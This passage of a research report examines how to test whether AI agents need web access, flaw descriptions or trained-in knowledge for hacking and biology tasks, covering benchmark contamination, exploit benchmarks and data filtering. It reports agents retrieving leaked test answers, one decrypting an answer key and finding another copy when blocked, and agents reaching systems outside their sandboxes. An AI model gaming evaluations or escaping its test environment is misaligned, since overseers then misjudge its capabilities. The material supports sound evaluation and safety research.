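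That result applies to one 2025 model in a favourable environment. The researchers had already installed security programs, so the agent had little need to download any. They had also blocked every site they could find that contained solutions, and any page that included a challenge's flag or distinctive name. On five larger simulated networks, all the models scored zero without hints, so those tests can't show whether an attack there requires the internet.

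Blocking can also remove material that a real user would have. In one biology test, agents must identify an error that someone has introduced into a published lab protocol. OpenAI blocked sources such as protocols.io, a public collection of protocols, to stop agents from copying the correction. But a person whose experiment had failed could look up the protocol there, so the test may understate how much browsing helps in practice. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench largely avoids this problem because its questions come from procedures that experts had used in their own labs and that aren't available online.

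### When the agent finds the answer online

Test questions often end up on public websites with their answers, so an agent with search can find the answer without solving the problem. Han and colleagues call this search-time contamination. On HLE, each of the three Perplexity agents retrieved a Hugging Face copy of the test for about 3% of the questions. Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on these questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was more than 20 points higher.

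Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. On GPQA, the records showed that the agents did no better on questions for which they had retrieved a copy of the test than on the others. But blocking Hugging Face lowered Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on the questions with retrieved copies, so the copies had been helping it, even though this wasn't visible from the records alone.

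A page about a test doesn't always contain the answers. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage.

| Level | What the agent retrieves | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata leakage | Search results that point to the test, or to sites that often host test questions | Compare web addresses with a list of patterns |
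| Question-context leakage | A page with the question's wording or source passage but not its answer | Measure the longest piece of text that the page shares with the question, relative to the question's length |
| Explicit answer leakage | A page with both the question and the correct answer | Ask a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, whether the page gives the answer |

On one test, Medbullets, the answer detector found 83.3% of the leaks that humans had labeled and raised no false alarms, so the true number of leaks is probably somewhat higher than the detector's count.

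Most of the experiments used Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent that searches the web repeatedly before it answers. Wang and colleagues ran it on six sets of medical questions with and without search.

| Questions | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Questions with explicit answer leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.7% |
| MMLU (medical) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% |
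| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| HLE (medical) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0% |

Only explicit answers consistently helped the agent. On MedMCQA, its provisional answers were correct 19% of the time just before it retrieved a page with the answer and 79% of the time one turn later. After metadata leakage, accuracy fell on every test, partly because the researchers counted turns without a provisional answer as wrong.

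Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on HLE. The HLE estimate matches the gap between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions and its 20.8% accuracy on the 77 without detected leakage. But those 77 questions may differ in difficulty from the full set. The detector found explicit answers for only three of the 149 questions. Even if the agent would have missed all three without those answers, they account for only 2 of the more than 9 percentage points it gained from search.

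On MedMCQA, the inflation may be larger. The agent correctly answered about 95% of the questions whose answers had leaked, compared with 72.5% of all questions when search was off. If the leaked questions were of average difficulty, the leaks account for about 5 of the 15 points that search added.

If an agent has been copying answers from the internet, cutting off its access makes the internet look necessary for the skill being tested. The agent's score falls, even though its medical reasoning is as good as before. The drop shows that the agent needed the internet to answer those published questions, but not that it needs the internet to solve new problems of the same kind, whose answers nobody has posted.

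An agent can also retrieve many answers it doesn't need. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer. With search off, it still scored 97%, two points lower than with search on.

Agents have looked up solutions in hacking tests as well. CAISI reported that GPT-5 and o3 found the flag or a walkthrough online in some runs of Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. It said that at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs contained a success of this kind. None of the other models in the sample, many of them older or weaker, succeeded this way. In 2026 The Decoder reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found that searching for solutions online was a common form of cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations.

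Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the test represents. CAISI objects to information that wouldn't be available in the setting the test is meant to imitate. A real attacker can find published instructions for exploiting an old flaw, but not for one that nobody else has discovered. An evaluator interested in attacks on old, unrepaired systems might therefore allow some pages that another evaluator would block.

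Filters also miss some sources of answers. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* describes 11 cases in which the answer came from published test materials. In two of these, the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answer key. The Decoder reported that when the model's web tool couldn't read the encrypted file, the model found another copy on Hugging Face. Blocking the original file would therefore not have been enough. The effect on the score was small, since 11 answers are less than 1% of the test.

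### Searching for what the model already knows

Some tests that seem to require search can be partly answered from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) took all tools away from six recent models and gave each model four attempts at every BrowseComp question. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once. Broad knowledge of the world may have been enough for this, even if the model hadn't seen the questions in training.

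The researchers then gave the models search again, but over a fixed collection of documents from which they had removed everything that supported the correct answers. With this search, the models solved 6.2% of the questions on average, compared with 26.1% without any tools, and all six did worse.

The researchers conclude that agents often use search to confirm their own guesses and don't reliably keep a correct guess when they find no support for it. Their analysis of the search queries fits this explanation. More than half of the queries were based on ideas that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and the agents often failed to use supporting evidence they had found. But the collection still contained irrelevant documents that looked relevant, and these may have misled the agents.

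Either way, removing the useful pages did more than take information away. An evaluator who relied on this condition alone would put residual success at 6.2% and greatly overestimate how much the agents needed those pages. For a hazardous task, 26.1% would be the safer figure, because an attacker could switch search off.

To test search on facts that models are unlikely to know, the researchers wrote 335 questions that each depend on something published in the preceding 90 days. They excluded widely reported events and used sources such as a public database of software vulnerabilities. Without tools, every model answered fewer than 2% of the questions correctly. With search, the 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2%, 14 to 36 points lower than their scores on BrowseComp.

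The new questions don't seem to be harder to research. Human searchers solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, in similar amounts of time. The models therefore probably scored lower on the new questions because they could recall less, though people and agents may find different questions difficult.

These agents nearly always required search for the new questions, but could answer many BrowseComp questions without it. The same could be true of break-ins, so a removal experiment that uses only old flaws could make search look less necessary than it is for attacking newly discovered flaws. The results can also become outdated, since later models may learn the new facts in training.

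### Checking that the agent was offline

A test that withholds internet access is valid only if the agent is actually offline. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed evaluations in which agents had reached systems outside the test. Chaos Labs' *Capture the Flag* reports that the agents in Anthropic's evaluations were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, although their machines were connected.

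An evaluator who relied on such a prompt would count connected runs as offline, which could make internet access look less necessary than it is. The evaluator therefore needs a manipulation check, a test of whether the experiment changed what it was supposed to change.

One such check is a canary request, a harmless request that the evaluator sends from inside the agent's sandbox to a server the evaluator controls. It should fail in the offline condition and succeed in the full-access condition, where success rules out a broken server as the reason for the offline failure. The evaluator should try every route the agent could use, including the system that looks up website addresses, the package mirror and any other machines in the test. Repeating the requests after the run can reveal a connection that opened during it.

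The evaluator should record network connections throughout the run from outside the sandbox, where the agent can't alter the log. A successful connection to anything except the permitted machines is a leak. Blocked attempts show what the agent tried to reach and may point to a function it was missing.

Canary strings, unlike canary requests, are distinctive pieces of text that researchers put into test datasets so that developers can recognise the datasets and leave them out of training. An evaluator could also search an agent's downloads for these strings, but this would miss some leaks. Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA with the string removed.

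Network logs and canary requests cannot detect a solution that is already inside the sandbox. CAISI reports that agents found a Cybench flag in a configuration file accidentally left accessible. Finding such leaks requires reading the transcripts, and CAISI recommends using language models to help because spot checks can miss rare events. Its staff confirmed each case of successful cheating it reported but acknowledge that its review tool may have missed others.

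Deleting the runs affected by a leak can bias the result, because the agents that found the leak may also be the most capable. Suppose the 200 break-in runs without search produced 40 successes, and 10 of those used a live connection that the evaluator meant to cut. The residual success is 15% if all 10 would have failed without the connection, and 20% if all 10 would have succeeded anyway. The evaluator can report this range if the connection never turned a success into a failure, but closing the leak and repeating the runs would give a more reliable estimate.

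## Withholding information about the target

An agent can look online for a description of the flaw it is trying to exploit. An evaluator can test whether the agent can find the flaw by itself by withholding that description and leaving the agent's tools unchanged. The result matters to software companies that keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it, because secrecy protects their customers from agents that need a description of the flaw but not from agents that can find it unaided.

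The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list is a public catalogue of known flaws, usually with a short description of each. A one-day vulnerability is a published flaw that some owners haven't repaired on their systems. A zero-day vulnerability is one the defenders don't know about. An evaluator can imitate a zero-day by withholding the description of a published flaw, although this may fail if the model's training data included information about the flaw.

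### GPT-4 with and without descriptions

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment of this kind, suggested that an agent almost always needs the description to exploit a flaw. The researchers collected 15 flaws in real open-source software, including website plugins and Python packages. Their agent was GPT-4 with 91 lines of code, and it could use a browser, a command line, web search, a file editor and a code interpreter. They gave it five attempts at each flaw in a sandbox and judged by hand whether it had succeeded.

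| | With the description | Without the description |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited at least once | 13 of 15 (87%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |
| Flaws correctly identified at least once | (supplied) | 33.3%, or 5 of 15 |
| Average number of actions | 24.3 | 21.3 |

Fang and colleagues concluded that their agent "requires the CVE description for high performance" and that it was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. The claim about descriptions is suitably narrow because it covers only this agent and only high performance. The agent did exploit one flaw without its description, so it would have been wrong to claim that GPT-4 could never do so.

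Nine other language models exploited none of the flaws even with descriptions, so the researchers ran only GPT-4 without them.

#### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A description identifies the flaw an agent should look for, and it may contain details that make the flaw easier to exploit. If descriptions helped only with finding flaws, an agent that found a flaw by itself should exploit it about as often as an agent with the description. GPT-4 exploited only one of the five flaws it identified by itself, compared with 87% of all flaws when it had descriptions.

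But those figures aren't directly comparable. The 87% comes from five attempts that all had the description. Without it, the agent may have identified a flaw in only one of its five attempts. With descriptions, single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. If the agent identified each of the five flaws in just one attempt, and each of those attempts had the same 40% chance of success, it had about a one in three chance of exploiting at most one flaw. So descriptions may have helped mainly by pointing to the flaw. If the agent had identified the flaws in most of its attempts, exploiting only one would suggest that it also lacked something else.

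It is also surprising that the agent took slightly fewer actions when it had to find a flaw before exploiting it. Fang and colleagues suspect that the limit on how much text GPT-4 could take in at once was partly responsible. In one case they describe, the agent listed several types of attack, but it would typically choose one, try variations of it and never go back to try another. They suggest that a planning component and subagents (further agents that the main one can start) might help. If so, the agent failed partly because of inadequate elicitation.

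#### What the agent could have known

The model's training data ended in November 2023, and 11 of the 15 flaws became public after that. With descriptions, the agent exploited 9 of these 11 and all four older flaws. Without descriptions, according to the paper, it identified 55.6% of the flaws from after the cutoff. No share of 11 flaws equals 55.6%, since the nearest is 6 of 11, or 54.5%. The figure does equal 5 of 9, so the researchers may have divided by the nine newer flaws the agent had exploited with descriptions. In that case, the correct figure would be 5 of 11, or 45%.

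If this explanation is right, all five flaws the agent identified were new, and it identified none of the four it could have read about in training. That would be weak evidence against the idea that it was remembering the flaws it identified.

Web search is a more serious uncertainty. The paper lists it among the agent's tools and does not report that the researchers switched it off when they withheld the descriptions. An agent with search could have looked up the software's known flaws and found the same descriptions online.

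A leak of this kind would normally raise the agent's success, so it can't explain the fall from 13 flaws to one. But the fall would then mean that the agent needed someone to give it the description, even though it could have looked for it itself. In that case, telling the agent in the prompt to check for known flaws might have restored much of its success.

#### How strong the evidence is

The bounds on the probability of necessity (PN) are easy to apply here because the researchers decided which runs had the description. In the full-access condition every run had it, so P(y) and P(x, y) are both 13/15. The residual success is 1/15, which gives a lower bound of

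$$\frac{13/15 - 1/15}{13/15} = \frac{12}{13} \approx 0.92$$

The upper bound is 1. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws when given a description and one when not. If that one was among the 13, then 12 of the 13 successes depended on the description. If it was one of the other two, all 13 did.

Fifteen flaws are too few to estimate the residual success rate precisely. For 1 success out of 15, the exact 95% confidence interval is about 0.2% to 32%. If the residual rate were 32%, the lower bound on PN would be 0.63, before allowing for sampling error in the 13 successes. The existence of an effect is much more certain than its size. At least 12 flaws changed from success to failure and at most one changed the other way, and a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time.

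The description was clearly very important for this agent, on these flaws and with five attempts. The same research group soon tested whether another agent built on GPT-4 would need it.

### A team of agents without descriptions

*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu et al., 2024) replaced the single agent with a team. A planning agent explores a website and decides what to try. A manager then chooses among six other agents, most of which specialise in one type of flaw, and passes on information from earlier runs. The team can therefore try several types of attack without relying on one agent to remember its failures and change approach. The researchers again used GPT-4, in a version with training data up to December 2023, and tested it only on website flaws made public later.

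The paper's results differ between versions. In the first version, the team exploited 53% of the flaws in five attempts without being given descriptions of them. That version gave the number of flaws as 15 but listed only 14. The current version gives the number as 14 and reports a success rate of 42%, or about 6 of 14.

The researchers ran the old single agent on the new flaws without descriptions, and it exploited about 21%, or 3 of 14. The team exploited 42%, so the fair estimate of the team's benefit is the rise from 21% to 42%. The single agent had scored only 7% in the earlier study, and its score tripled because the flaws were different and the model was slightly newer.

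Even that estimate is uncertain. In the best case for the team, it exploited the same three flaws as the single agent and three more, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The first version's results for single attempts favour the team more strongly. Its success rate there was 33.3%, 4.5 times the single agent's. However, that version's cost estimate uses a success rate of 18%, so it isn't clear which figure is right.

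The experiment is much better evidence that descriptions aren't strictly required, because a GPT-4 agent exploited about six flaws without them. The first study's dramatic result was therefore due largely to its scaffold and its choice of flaws. The developers removed the requirement by writing more software around the same family of models, without training a new one.

The team cost $4.39 per run on average, compared with $3.52 for the single agent in the earlier study, so a larger budget probably explains little of the improvement. The extra components seem to have mattered more. When the researchers replaced the specialists with one general agent, success in five attempts fell by 27% in the first version. It fell by 20% when they removed the five or six documents that each specialist could consult. If these are percentage points, they correspond to four and three fewer flaws out of 15.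 The researchers call both components necessary for high performance, but the team still exploited some flaws with either one removed, so by the definitions used here they were helpful but not required.

The documents also mean that the team was not entirely without information. They covered general types of flaw, not the particular flaws in the test, but a general guide may partly substitute for a specific description by suggesting what to look for.

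#### Whether the descriptions were really missing

Henke (2025) writes in *AutoPentest*'s review of earlier work that the team's prompts did contain the official CVE descriptions, which would make it questionable to call the flaws zero-days. If Henke is right, the 42% is a result with full access and doesn't show how well the agent works without the descriptions.

The first version of the paper contains an ambiguous sentence. The researchers write that they used one prompt template but modified it "for each vulnerability". This could mean they wrote one prompt for each type of flaw, which would fit a team of specialists, or that they added information about every individual flaw. In the current version, the researchers explain more clearly that they customised the prompts for individual flaws with details "such as a user account", which is useful to an attacker but doesn't describe the flaw.

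Other parts of the paper also count against the objection.

- The researchers compared the team with a single agent that had the description, which they treated as an upper bound on performance. The comparison would make little sense if the team had the description too.
- In a run that they describe in detail, the team used three specialists, and two of them received only generic instructions. One of these two failed in all three of its runs, looking for a type of flaw that wasn't among those chosen for that website.
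- The team failed on a flaw in the ticketing program alf.io because it couldn't find the relevant address, which the website never mentions. The single agent in the earlier study had exploited the same flaw with its description.

None of this is conclusive, because a description can omit an important address and an agent can ignore information in its prompt. But Henke quotes no prompt to support the claim, and the paper's account fits much better with a team that lacked descriptions. The researchers also checked that the agents didn't search for the flaws online, a possibility the earlier study hadn't ruled out.

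The account affects how broadly the result applies. In the run described in detail, the agents logged in with credentials the researchers supplied. The agents' success therefore shows what an attacker with an ordinary account might do, and an outsider without one might be less successful.

### Adding information in steps

An information ladder is a series of conditions, each giving the agent a little more information about the target than the last. It separates the facts an agent might need, so it can show which ones mattered when a comparison with and without the whole description can't. Restoring internet access in steps instead separates the sources an agent might use.

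*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,507 past flaws in 188 software projects, with four levels of information about the target. The agent has to produce an input that triggers the flaw and crashes the program. The crash proves that the flaw exists but is usually much less than a complete attack.

| Level | What the agent receives | Success of GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program's source code before the repair | 3.5% |
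| 1 | Also a written description, with a median length of 24 words | 9.4% |
| 2 | Also a record of where the program was when a known input crashed it | higher than level 1 |
| 3 | Also the repair and the repaired source code | higher than level 1 |

The success rates are for OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold for coding agents. Withholding a couple of dozen words cut GPT-4.1's success rate from 9.4% to 3.5%. The lower bound on PN is therefore (9.4 − 3.5)/9.4, or about 0.63, compared with 0.92 in the first study.

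The level 3 condition imitates a real situation in which a company publishes a repair and an attacker can study what changed, work out the flaw, and attack systems whose owners haven't installed the repair. Withholding only the written description from an agent that has the repair may remove very little information, because the repair contains much of what the description says.

Wang and colleagues also looked separately at the 142 flaws that became public after GPT-4.1's training data ended. On these, the agent succeeded 5 times at level 0 (3.5%) and 8 times at level 1. The level 0 rate is the same as for the full set, so there is no sign that the model was finding flaws by remembering them. The description seems to help less on the newer flaws, but chance could easily produce a difference of three successes.

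*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 40 flaws in 25 systems. Organisations had paid rewards to the people who reported these flaws. The agents had up to three attempts at each task, in four settings that gave them increasing information about the flaw: none, its general type, its type and the title of the original report, and the entire report. The eight agents succeeded on between 0% and 12.5% of tasks with no information, and on between 32.5% and 67.5% with the full report. Performance improved as the researchers added information.

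Telling the agents the type of flaw nearly doubled the total rewards for the flaws they found, from $9,700 with no information to $18,705. But an attacker who doesn't know the type could run the agent once for each entry in the standard list, the Common Weakness Enumeration, which has fewer than 1,000 entries. One of those runs would have the correct information. Zhang and colleagues similarly compare telling an agent the type to giving it more computing power.

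An agent that requires the type of flaw when allowed three attempts may not require it when allowed a few thousand, because it can then try each type. It couldn't do the same for a full report, because there are far too many possible reports. Withholding a fact therefore gives lasting protection only if the agent can't easily guess it.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o agents on 40 critical flaws in web applications under only two conditions, with and without a description of the flaw. The best result with five attempts was 13% without a description and 25% with one. These figures are uncertain because the paper's introduction gives 13% as the best result with descriptions. Even if they are right, they compare the best scaffold in each condition, which may not be the same one.

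A more recent benchmark, *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), tested GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. With more information about the target, the model's success rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0% on web tasks and from 31.7% to 46.3% on post-exploitation tasks, which cover what an attacker does after getting into a system.

The next table compares the results. The relative loss is the share of an agent's success rate that disappears when it has less information.

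| Study and agent | Less information | More information | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 | 7% | 87% | 92% |
| Zhu and colleagues, best GPT-4o agents | 13% | 25% | 48% |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 9.4% | 63% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a custom scaffold | 5.0% | 67.5% | 93% |
| Zhang and colleagues, o3 in Codex | 12.5% | 47.5% | 74% |
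| *AgentCyberRange*, GPT-5.5 on web tasks | 16.1% | 33.0% | 51% |
| *AgentCyberRange*, GPT-5.5 on post-exploitation | 31.7% | 46.3% | 32% |

The newest agent keeps a larger share of its success than most of the others, but the table isn't enough to establish a trend. GPT-4o lost a smaller share than the later o3, probably because the tasks, the information and the scoring were different. The absolute success rates are more informative about risk. GPT-5.5 succeeded on almost a third of post-exploitation tasks with less information, so it would be quite wrong to call the extra information a requirement there.

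### When any flaw will do

Withholding the description of a flaw can also change what the agent is trying to do. An agent usually attacks the flaw described to it, but without a description it may find a different one that is just as useful to an attacker. Whether that counts as success depends on how the evaluator scores the test.

Suppose a program has five flaws, and an agent without descriptions has an independent 10% chance of finding and exploiting each one. If only one particular flaw counts, the agent's success rate is 10%. If any of them counts, the rate is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If the same agent always succeeds with a description, an evaluator who compares only the success rates without one would judge the description about four times less important by the second measure.

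Real agents do find flaws that evaluators didn't expect. In the detailed run from the sequel, one of the team's specialists exploited a real flaw other than the one in the CVE entry. AutoGPT, one of the scaffolds that Zhu and colleagues tested, did better in five attempts without descriptions than with them. The researchers found from its reasoning logs that it could look for easier flaws when it had no description, but was more likely to use its attempts on a hard one when it had one. This violates monotonicity, because the description turned some successes into failures.

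The scoring rules differ between the benchmarks, so their lowest levels don't measure the same thing.

| Benchmark | What counts as success without a description |
|---|---|
| CyberGym | A crash that the repair for the chosen flaw prevents |
| BountyBench | Any of the flaws listed for that version of the system, or damage that the automatic checks detect |
| CVE-Bench | Any of eight kinds of attack on the application, through any flaw |

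CyberGym's 3.5% therefore likely understates how often an agent can find some flaw. While trying to reproduce known flaws, the agents produced 759 inputs that crashed the repaired versions of programs, and 35 of these still crashed the latest versions. After removing duplicates, Wang and colleagues confirmed nine previously unreported flaws, none of which would have counted as a success on the benchmark.

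BountyBench changes the target between its lowest and highest information levels. An agent with no information can succeed through any listed flaw, while an agent with the full report has to achieve one particular result. The broader target makes the no-information setting easier, which hides some of the report's benefit. But unlisted flaws often don't count, which makes that setting harder than it would be for a real attacker, and the two biases may not cancel out.

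An evaluator can avoid most of this confusion by recording, for every run, whether the agent exploited the chosen flaw and whether it got in by any route. The success rate on the chosen flaw shows whether the agent requires the description to exploit it. The overall success rate is a better guide to what withholding descriptions would prevent. A company that keeps one flaw secret should rely on the first rate only if the rest of its software is sound, since an agent could otherwise get in through another flaw.

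### Why the requirement weakens

The best evidence that descriptions have become less necessary comes from experiments that withhold them and vary the agent. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, both running in OpenHands, to look for previously unknown flaws in the latest versions of 431 open-source projects. Neither model had a description, because no one had yet discovered the flaws. GPT-4.1 found 7 and GPT-5 found 22, with four in common.

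The scaffold was the same, so it can't explain the difference. But GPT-5 also used high reasoning effort, which let it generate much more text to work through a problem before acting. When given descriptions of the flaws, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reproduced 7.8% of them, slightly fewer than GPT-4.1's 9.4%. On a sample of 300 flaws, raising its reasoning effort from minimal to high increased its success from 7.7% to 22.0%. So GPT-5's advantage in finding new flaws probably depended heavily on the extra computation. A better model also contributed, because a model has to be able to use that computation productively. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only slightly from extended reasoning.

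The effect of the scaffold is clearest in BountyBench, where two models each ran in two scaffolds.

| Model | Scaffold | Successes with no information | Successes with the full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Codex | 5 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| o3 | Custom agent | 0 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Code | 2 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Custom agent | 2 of 40 | 27 of 40 |

An evaluator who tested o3 only in the custom agent could have concluded that it requires information about the flaw. In Codex, the same model found five flaws without that information. Five changes in the same direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so this evidence is suggestive but not firm. Claude did equally well in both scaffolds without information, so changing the scaffold doesn't always help. The custom agents were also limited to 50 calls to the model, so some of o3's improvement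 may come from being allowed more calls in Codex.

Codex might have done even better, because o3 refused to continue in 14.1% of its Codex runs, compared with 0.37% of its runs in the custom agent. Refusals lower the measured success rate without showing that the agent lacks an ability. An attacker who got around the refusals would have a stronger agent than the one in the table.

Scaffolds can also differ in which flaws they suit. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four scaffolds, with descriptions of the flaws, and the success rates were similar. Counting a flaw as solved if any of the four scaffolds succeeded raises the rate to 18.4%, almost twice that of the best single scaffold. Part of this gain comes from making four attempts instead of one. Running a single scaffold four times would show how much, and without that comparison we can't tell whether using different scaffolds helps more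 than repeating one.

These results help explain how a requirement can stop applying. The 2024 single agent still needs descriptions to perform well, but an attacker can use a different agent. A developer who relied on the finding would have needed to repeat the test without descriptions whenever a stronger model, a better scaffold or a cheaper way to make many attempts became available.

The success rate with full access gives some indication of how quickly an agent that gets better at finding flaws could get better at attacking them. GPT-4 could exploit 13 of the 15 flaws once it knew what to look for, so finding them was the main obstacle left. In CyberGym, GPT-4.1 failed on more than 90% of tasks even with a description, so getting better at finding those flaws would help it much less until it also got better at triggering them.

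## Removing knowledge from the model itself

Withholding the description of a flaw achieves little if the model already learned about the flaw in training. As in the password example, where the agent could look up the password or recall it, the evaluator also has to prevent recall, which means removing the knowledge from the weights. The full-access and withheld conditions then use different models, so the comparison isolates the effect of the missing knowledge only if the models are otherwise alike.

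### Three ways to take knowledge out

Developers can filter documents on a subject out of the training data. The natural comparison is a second model of the same design, trained on the same amount of unfiltered text. Training two models is expensive, and the unfiltered model will also have learned things besides the target knowledge from the documents that the filter removed.

A cheaper approach, called unlearning, is to train a finished model further so that it stops using the knowledge. One such method, circuit breaking, acts on a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The extra training pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original pattern and leaves those for harmless text mostly unchanged. The evaluator can compare the treated model with its earlier version, which had the same original training. However, the knowledge may still be in the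 weights.

Developers can also steer the knowledge into a small group of parameters (individual weights) during training and then delete those parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in its review of earlier work. One training run produces a model with the knowledge, which a developer might offer only to trusted users, and a model without it. In principle, this method gives the most closely matched pair of models, but some of the knowledge may have spread to other parameters, or the deleted ones may have had other uses.

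| Method | Comparison model | Why a difference may not reflect missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | A model trained separately on unfiltered data | The removed documents also taught other things |
| Suppressing the knowledge afterwards | The same model before the extra training | The knowledge may remain, and the extra training may damage other abilities |
| Confining it to parameters and deleting them | The same model with those parameters in place | The knowledge may have spread, or the parameters may have had other uses |

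### Training a model that never read about the subject

In August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues published *Deep Ignorance*, a detailed test of filtering. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages. The last 50 billion included many more scientific papers and worked questions.

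One model learned from the unfiltered data. The others learned from filtered versions, and saw a small share of the remaining documents twice to make up for the missing text. All the models had the same design, settings and amount of training. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by one of the research groups behind the study, this allows causal claims about the filtering.

The researchers wanted to remove knowledge related to biological threats. They used a harmless stand-in for this knowledge, published papers that experts had labelled as relevant. A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from these papers, and a filter flagged every document that contained at least two of them. A second stage could then use a classifier, a small model trained to recognise relevant documents, to select which flagged documents to remove.

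The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the keywords flagged. This was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. The weak filter was identical in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%.

The keywords caught 98% of the relevant documents in a labelled test collection, but only 44% of the documents they flagged were relevant. The keywords included "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", so the strong filter must also have removed a lot of ordinary biology.

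### What the filtered models no longer knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Many of the original questions can be guessed from the answer options. Always choosing the longest option gives a score of 46%, and three language models all answered the same 405 questions correctly when shown only the options. The researchers removed those 405, which left 868.

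The researchers also made a fill-in version with 1,076 questions. They measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without ever showing it the options together, and count the most likely answer as its choice. Random guessing would score 25% on either version.

| Model | Multiple choice | Fill-in | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
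| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy a is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

By this measure, the unfiltered model's knowledge covered about 15% of the fill-in questions and 24% of the multiple-choice questions. The strongly filtered model's knowledge covered none of the fill-in questions but 14% of the multiple-choice questions. It may have kept some knowledge that the fill-in test was too difficult to reveal, or it may have ruled out wrong options from their wording. The questions that remained were harder to guess than the original set, but some could probably still be guessed.

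A filtered model could also score badly because it had seen fewer multiple-choice questions in training. To check this, the researchers gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered model extra practice on nearly 99,000 such questions, with the relevant biology filtered out. Both improved by about 2 percentage points, and the gap between them stayed at almost 10 points, so lack of practice doesn't explain it.

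The low scores don't yet show that any useful task requires the knowledge. A recall test requires the recalled facts by design, so here it mainly serves to check whether the filter worked. To find out whether a task requires knowledge in the weights, the researchers needed a test that the model could also pass without recalling the facts.

### When the answer is in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the relevant papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were supposed to be answerable by an expert from memory, hard for anyone else without the abstract, and trivial with it. They tested every model closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

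The researchers plotted the scores in a bar chart, and EleutherAI describes the pattern in words.

| | Closed-book | Open-book |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | Better than the filtered model | Good |
| Filtered model | Close to random guessing | Nearly as good as the unfiltered model |

Filtering made a large difference when the model didn't have the abstract, but only a small one when it did. The model's weights and the abstract are therefore substitute sources of knowledge, like the port scanner and the Python script. The model doesn't need the knowledge in its weights to answer these questions if it can look it up. An evaluator who ran only the closed-book test would have concluded that it does.

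EleutherAI suggests the small remaining gap exists because a model does best when it can combine what it reads with what it already knows. This is plausible, since a reader who knows the subject will misunderstand fewer abstracts.

The models in these tests had no chatbot training. They answered one question at a time rather than working as agents, and never had to search. EleutherAI compares the open-book condition to perfect retrieval, because the prompt contained the right passage and nothing misleading. An agent has to decide what to search for, recognise useful pages among many others and often combine facts from several pages. Background knowledge may help with all of this, so an agent that lacks it could do considerably worse than the open-book scores suggest. To find out, an evaluator would have to build agents on both models and run each with and without search.

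O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model that depends on search probably adds little danger, since a person could use the same search tool directly. This argument is reasonable when the person needs a single fact, but weaker for a long task, where an agent might save them weeks of reading.

In the open-book test, by contrast, when the researchers applied circuit breaking to the filtered models, the models resisted answering correctly even with the answer in the prompt. This resistance is useful in a safeguard but a serious flaw in a removal experiment, because the treatment disrupted the models' ability to use what they were reading as well as removing stored knowledge. An evaluator who relied on circuit breaking alone might conclude that the questions require knowledge in the weights, even though the models with filtering alone answered most of them without it.

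### Halving the biology data for gpt-oss

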